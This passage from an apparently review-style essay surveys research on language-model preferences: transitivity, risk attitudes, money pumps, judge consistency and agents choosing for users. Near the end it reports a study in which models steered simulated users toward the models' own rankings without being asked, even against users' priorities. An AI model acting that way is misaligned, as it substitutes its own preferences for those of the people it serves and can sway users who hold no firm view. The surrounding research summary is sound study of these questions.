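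Chawla and colleagues say that this rules out any single ranking with noise, which is right if the noise is the same for every item. But Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance, so their formula can violate the condition, as it does for the plane with a large variance.

As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture in which the model draws one of several rankings each time it chooses. The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. It also resembles a multi-utility representation, because the model's choices vary mainly where its rankings disagree, as with the labeller and the two medical answers. This is the best indirect evidence that some language models have gaps in their preferences.

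But the extra rankings do not necessarily represent competing values. City populations have only one correct order, yet it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about them, which inconsistent guesses could explain. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers on every task except the jokes.

### Newer models and expected value

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured how models choose between a gamble and a sure amount. In the basic version, the gamble gave an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure amount rose from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. A model's certainty equivalent is the point at which it switches to the sure amount. For a model that maximises expected value, the fitted certainty equivalent is about 9.5, halfway between the last offer it refuses and the first it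 accepts.

The full-size OpenAI models moved towards that figure, from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. They also became more stable. Rewording the question and swapping the options had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 was the exception; its certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the offers together or one at a time.

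Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more stable because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it, and the result of that calculation doesn't depend on how the question is worded. Most of the older models could do the calculation too, but they more often chose differently because of details in the scenario. In realistic scenarios, GPT-4o ignored the story altogether in 35 per cent of its answers, and GPT-5.6 did so in 93 per cent.

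The newer models do not always follow this rule. As the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting about 8 per cent less than the gamble's expected value, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting about 10 per cent less to accepting about 24 per cent less. Someone who planned to let these models manage large sums would therefore underestimate their risk aversion by testing them only with small ones.

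This experiment also comes close to a small-improvement test, because each sure amount is slightly better than the one before. Most frontier models switched from always gambling to never gambling within a single step, so any gap between the gamble and the sure amount must be very narrow. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several versions of the experiment, which could reflect noise or a gap. But gaps are least likely in choices like these, where both options are amounts of the same thing and a simple formula ranks them.

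The scenarios without an obvious formula are more revealing. Some concerned farm policy or an AI system's autonomy and didn't state what harm a low result would do. In three of these, small changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15 to 24 per cent of the distance between the gamble's two payoffs. The shift was only 1 to 6 per cent when the prompt stated a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that when the prompt is vague, the model decides afresh each time whether to maximise the number or show restraint. We would expect this from an agent with two standards and no fixed way to weigh them.

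### Tests with money pumps

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted value from language models with money pumps and Dutch books. This shows that some models are exploitable in practice, but not whether intransitive or incomplete preferences are responsible. A tester could find out by charging for each swap, since a model would have no reason to pay to swap between options it doesn't rank.

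Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences. Even if that is true, the violations could be small. A model whose choices form a cycle once in a million triples would not be ideally rational, but a dealer would struggle to profit from it.

The earlier paper *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) tested whether a model objects to its own cycles, as Savage did to his. The researchers had a model choose between resources in a card game, listed every cycle in its choices, and asked it whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove each one.

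### Are these preferences at all?

Sceptics argue that a model's answers depend too much on the question to count as preferences. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect, and paying with a gift card had the smallest. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a person may well want something different for a treat, but it is harder to see why paying with a gift card should matter.

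Defenders can point to *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), which found that most models kept their rank, from cautious to bold, across very different tasks. Context could still have large effects, because every model could become more cautious in one setting without the ranking changing.

The forced format is a more serious problem for claims about completeness. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* adds an option to do neither task and rates it zero, so each task's rating shows how it compares with doing nothing. This identifies tasks a model would rather avoid, but it doesn't reveal a preferential gap between two tasks the model likes. Allowing ties may not help either. When Xu and colleagues let judges declare a tie, the order of the options affected the verdicts more and intransitivity increased.

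A third objection is that models only imitate the preferences in human text. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test of this using two invented currencies of equal value. The researchers told models that people still prefer 11 units of one currency to 12 of the other, then asked the models which they would choose. A model that shows the same bias is copying, since nothing about the currencies justifies the bias.

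Mazeika and colleagues reply that copying isolated opinions would not produce rankings that fit together so well. But text by millions of people who disagree could produce the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues found. The origin of a preference often doesn't matter in practice, because a copied preference can still affect a model's advice. Whether the preference carries over to other settings matters more, and it doesn't always. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard questionnaires than in strategic games.

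### Using models as judges

A developer who uses a language model as a judge should present each pair in both orders and compare each system with several others. Comparing every pair of systems takes a lot of computation, but Xu and colleagues got almost the same ranking with a tournament that matches each new system against opponents of similar strength. Adding one more system to a ranking of 20 takes about 5 sets of comparisons this way, instead of 20.

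Asking the judge to reason step by step is not a reliable remedy, because it made GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo less sensitive to the order of the answers but made their verdicts more intransitive. Both judges are now old, so developers need to repeat these checks on the judge they use. They should also be wary of small differences between systems of similar quality, where the better judge's verdicts were most often intransitive.

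### Using models to choose for people

An agent that shops or books travel may ask a language model how much its user would pay for each option. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. For example, the model might estimate that a user would pay €60 for a train ticket and €50 for a bus ticket, but would pay €18 to swap the bus ticket for the train ticket. An agent that acts on each answer could buy the bus ticket for €50, then pay €18 to swap it, spending €68 in total on a train ticket that it values at €60. Asking for the prices once and deriving every trade from them would prevent this loss, though the prices might still be wrong.

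An agent's preferences can be consistent and still differ from those of the user it chooses for. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for themselves, for a person and for another AI system. Four of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose similarly for all three. Kimi K3 was far more cautious for a person than for itself, with certainty equivalents of 7.8 and 9.6 tokens respectively. Caution may suit many users better, but neither approach replaces asking the user how much risk they want to take.

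The donation study is also concerning because the models based their advice on their own rankings without being told to. In the final version by Slama and colleagues, some of the simulated users had priorities that conflicted with the model's preferences. A user with a preferential gap would be especially easy to influence, since they have no preference to weigh against the advice.

Models also tend to miss such gaps when users describe them. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their test on bundles of items, with the rankings written in ordinary language. The two models they tried still almost never said that they couldn't decide, although they correctly answered every comparable question that had a definite answer. An agent that books travel should therefore record what the user has ranked, and ask before treating its own choice between the train and the plane as the user's.
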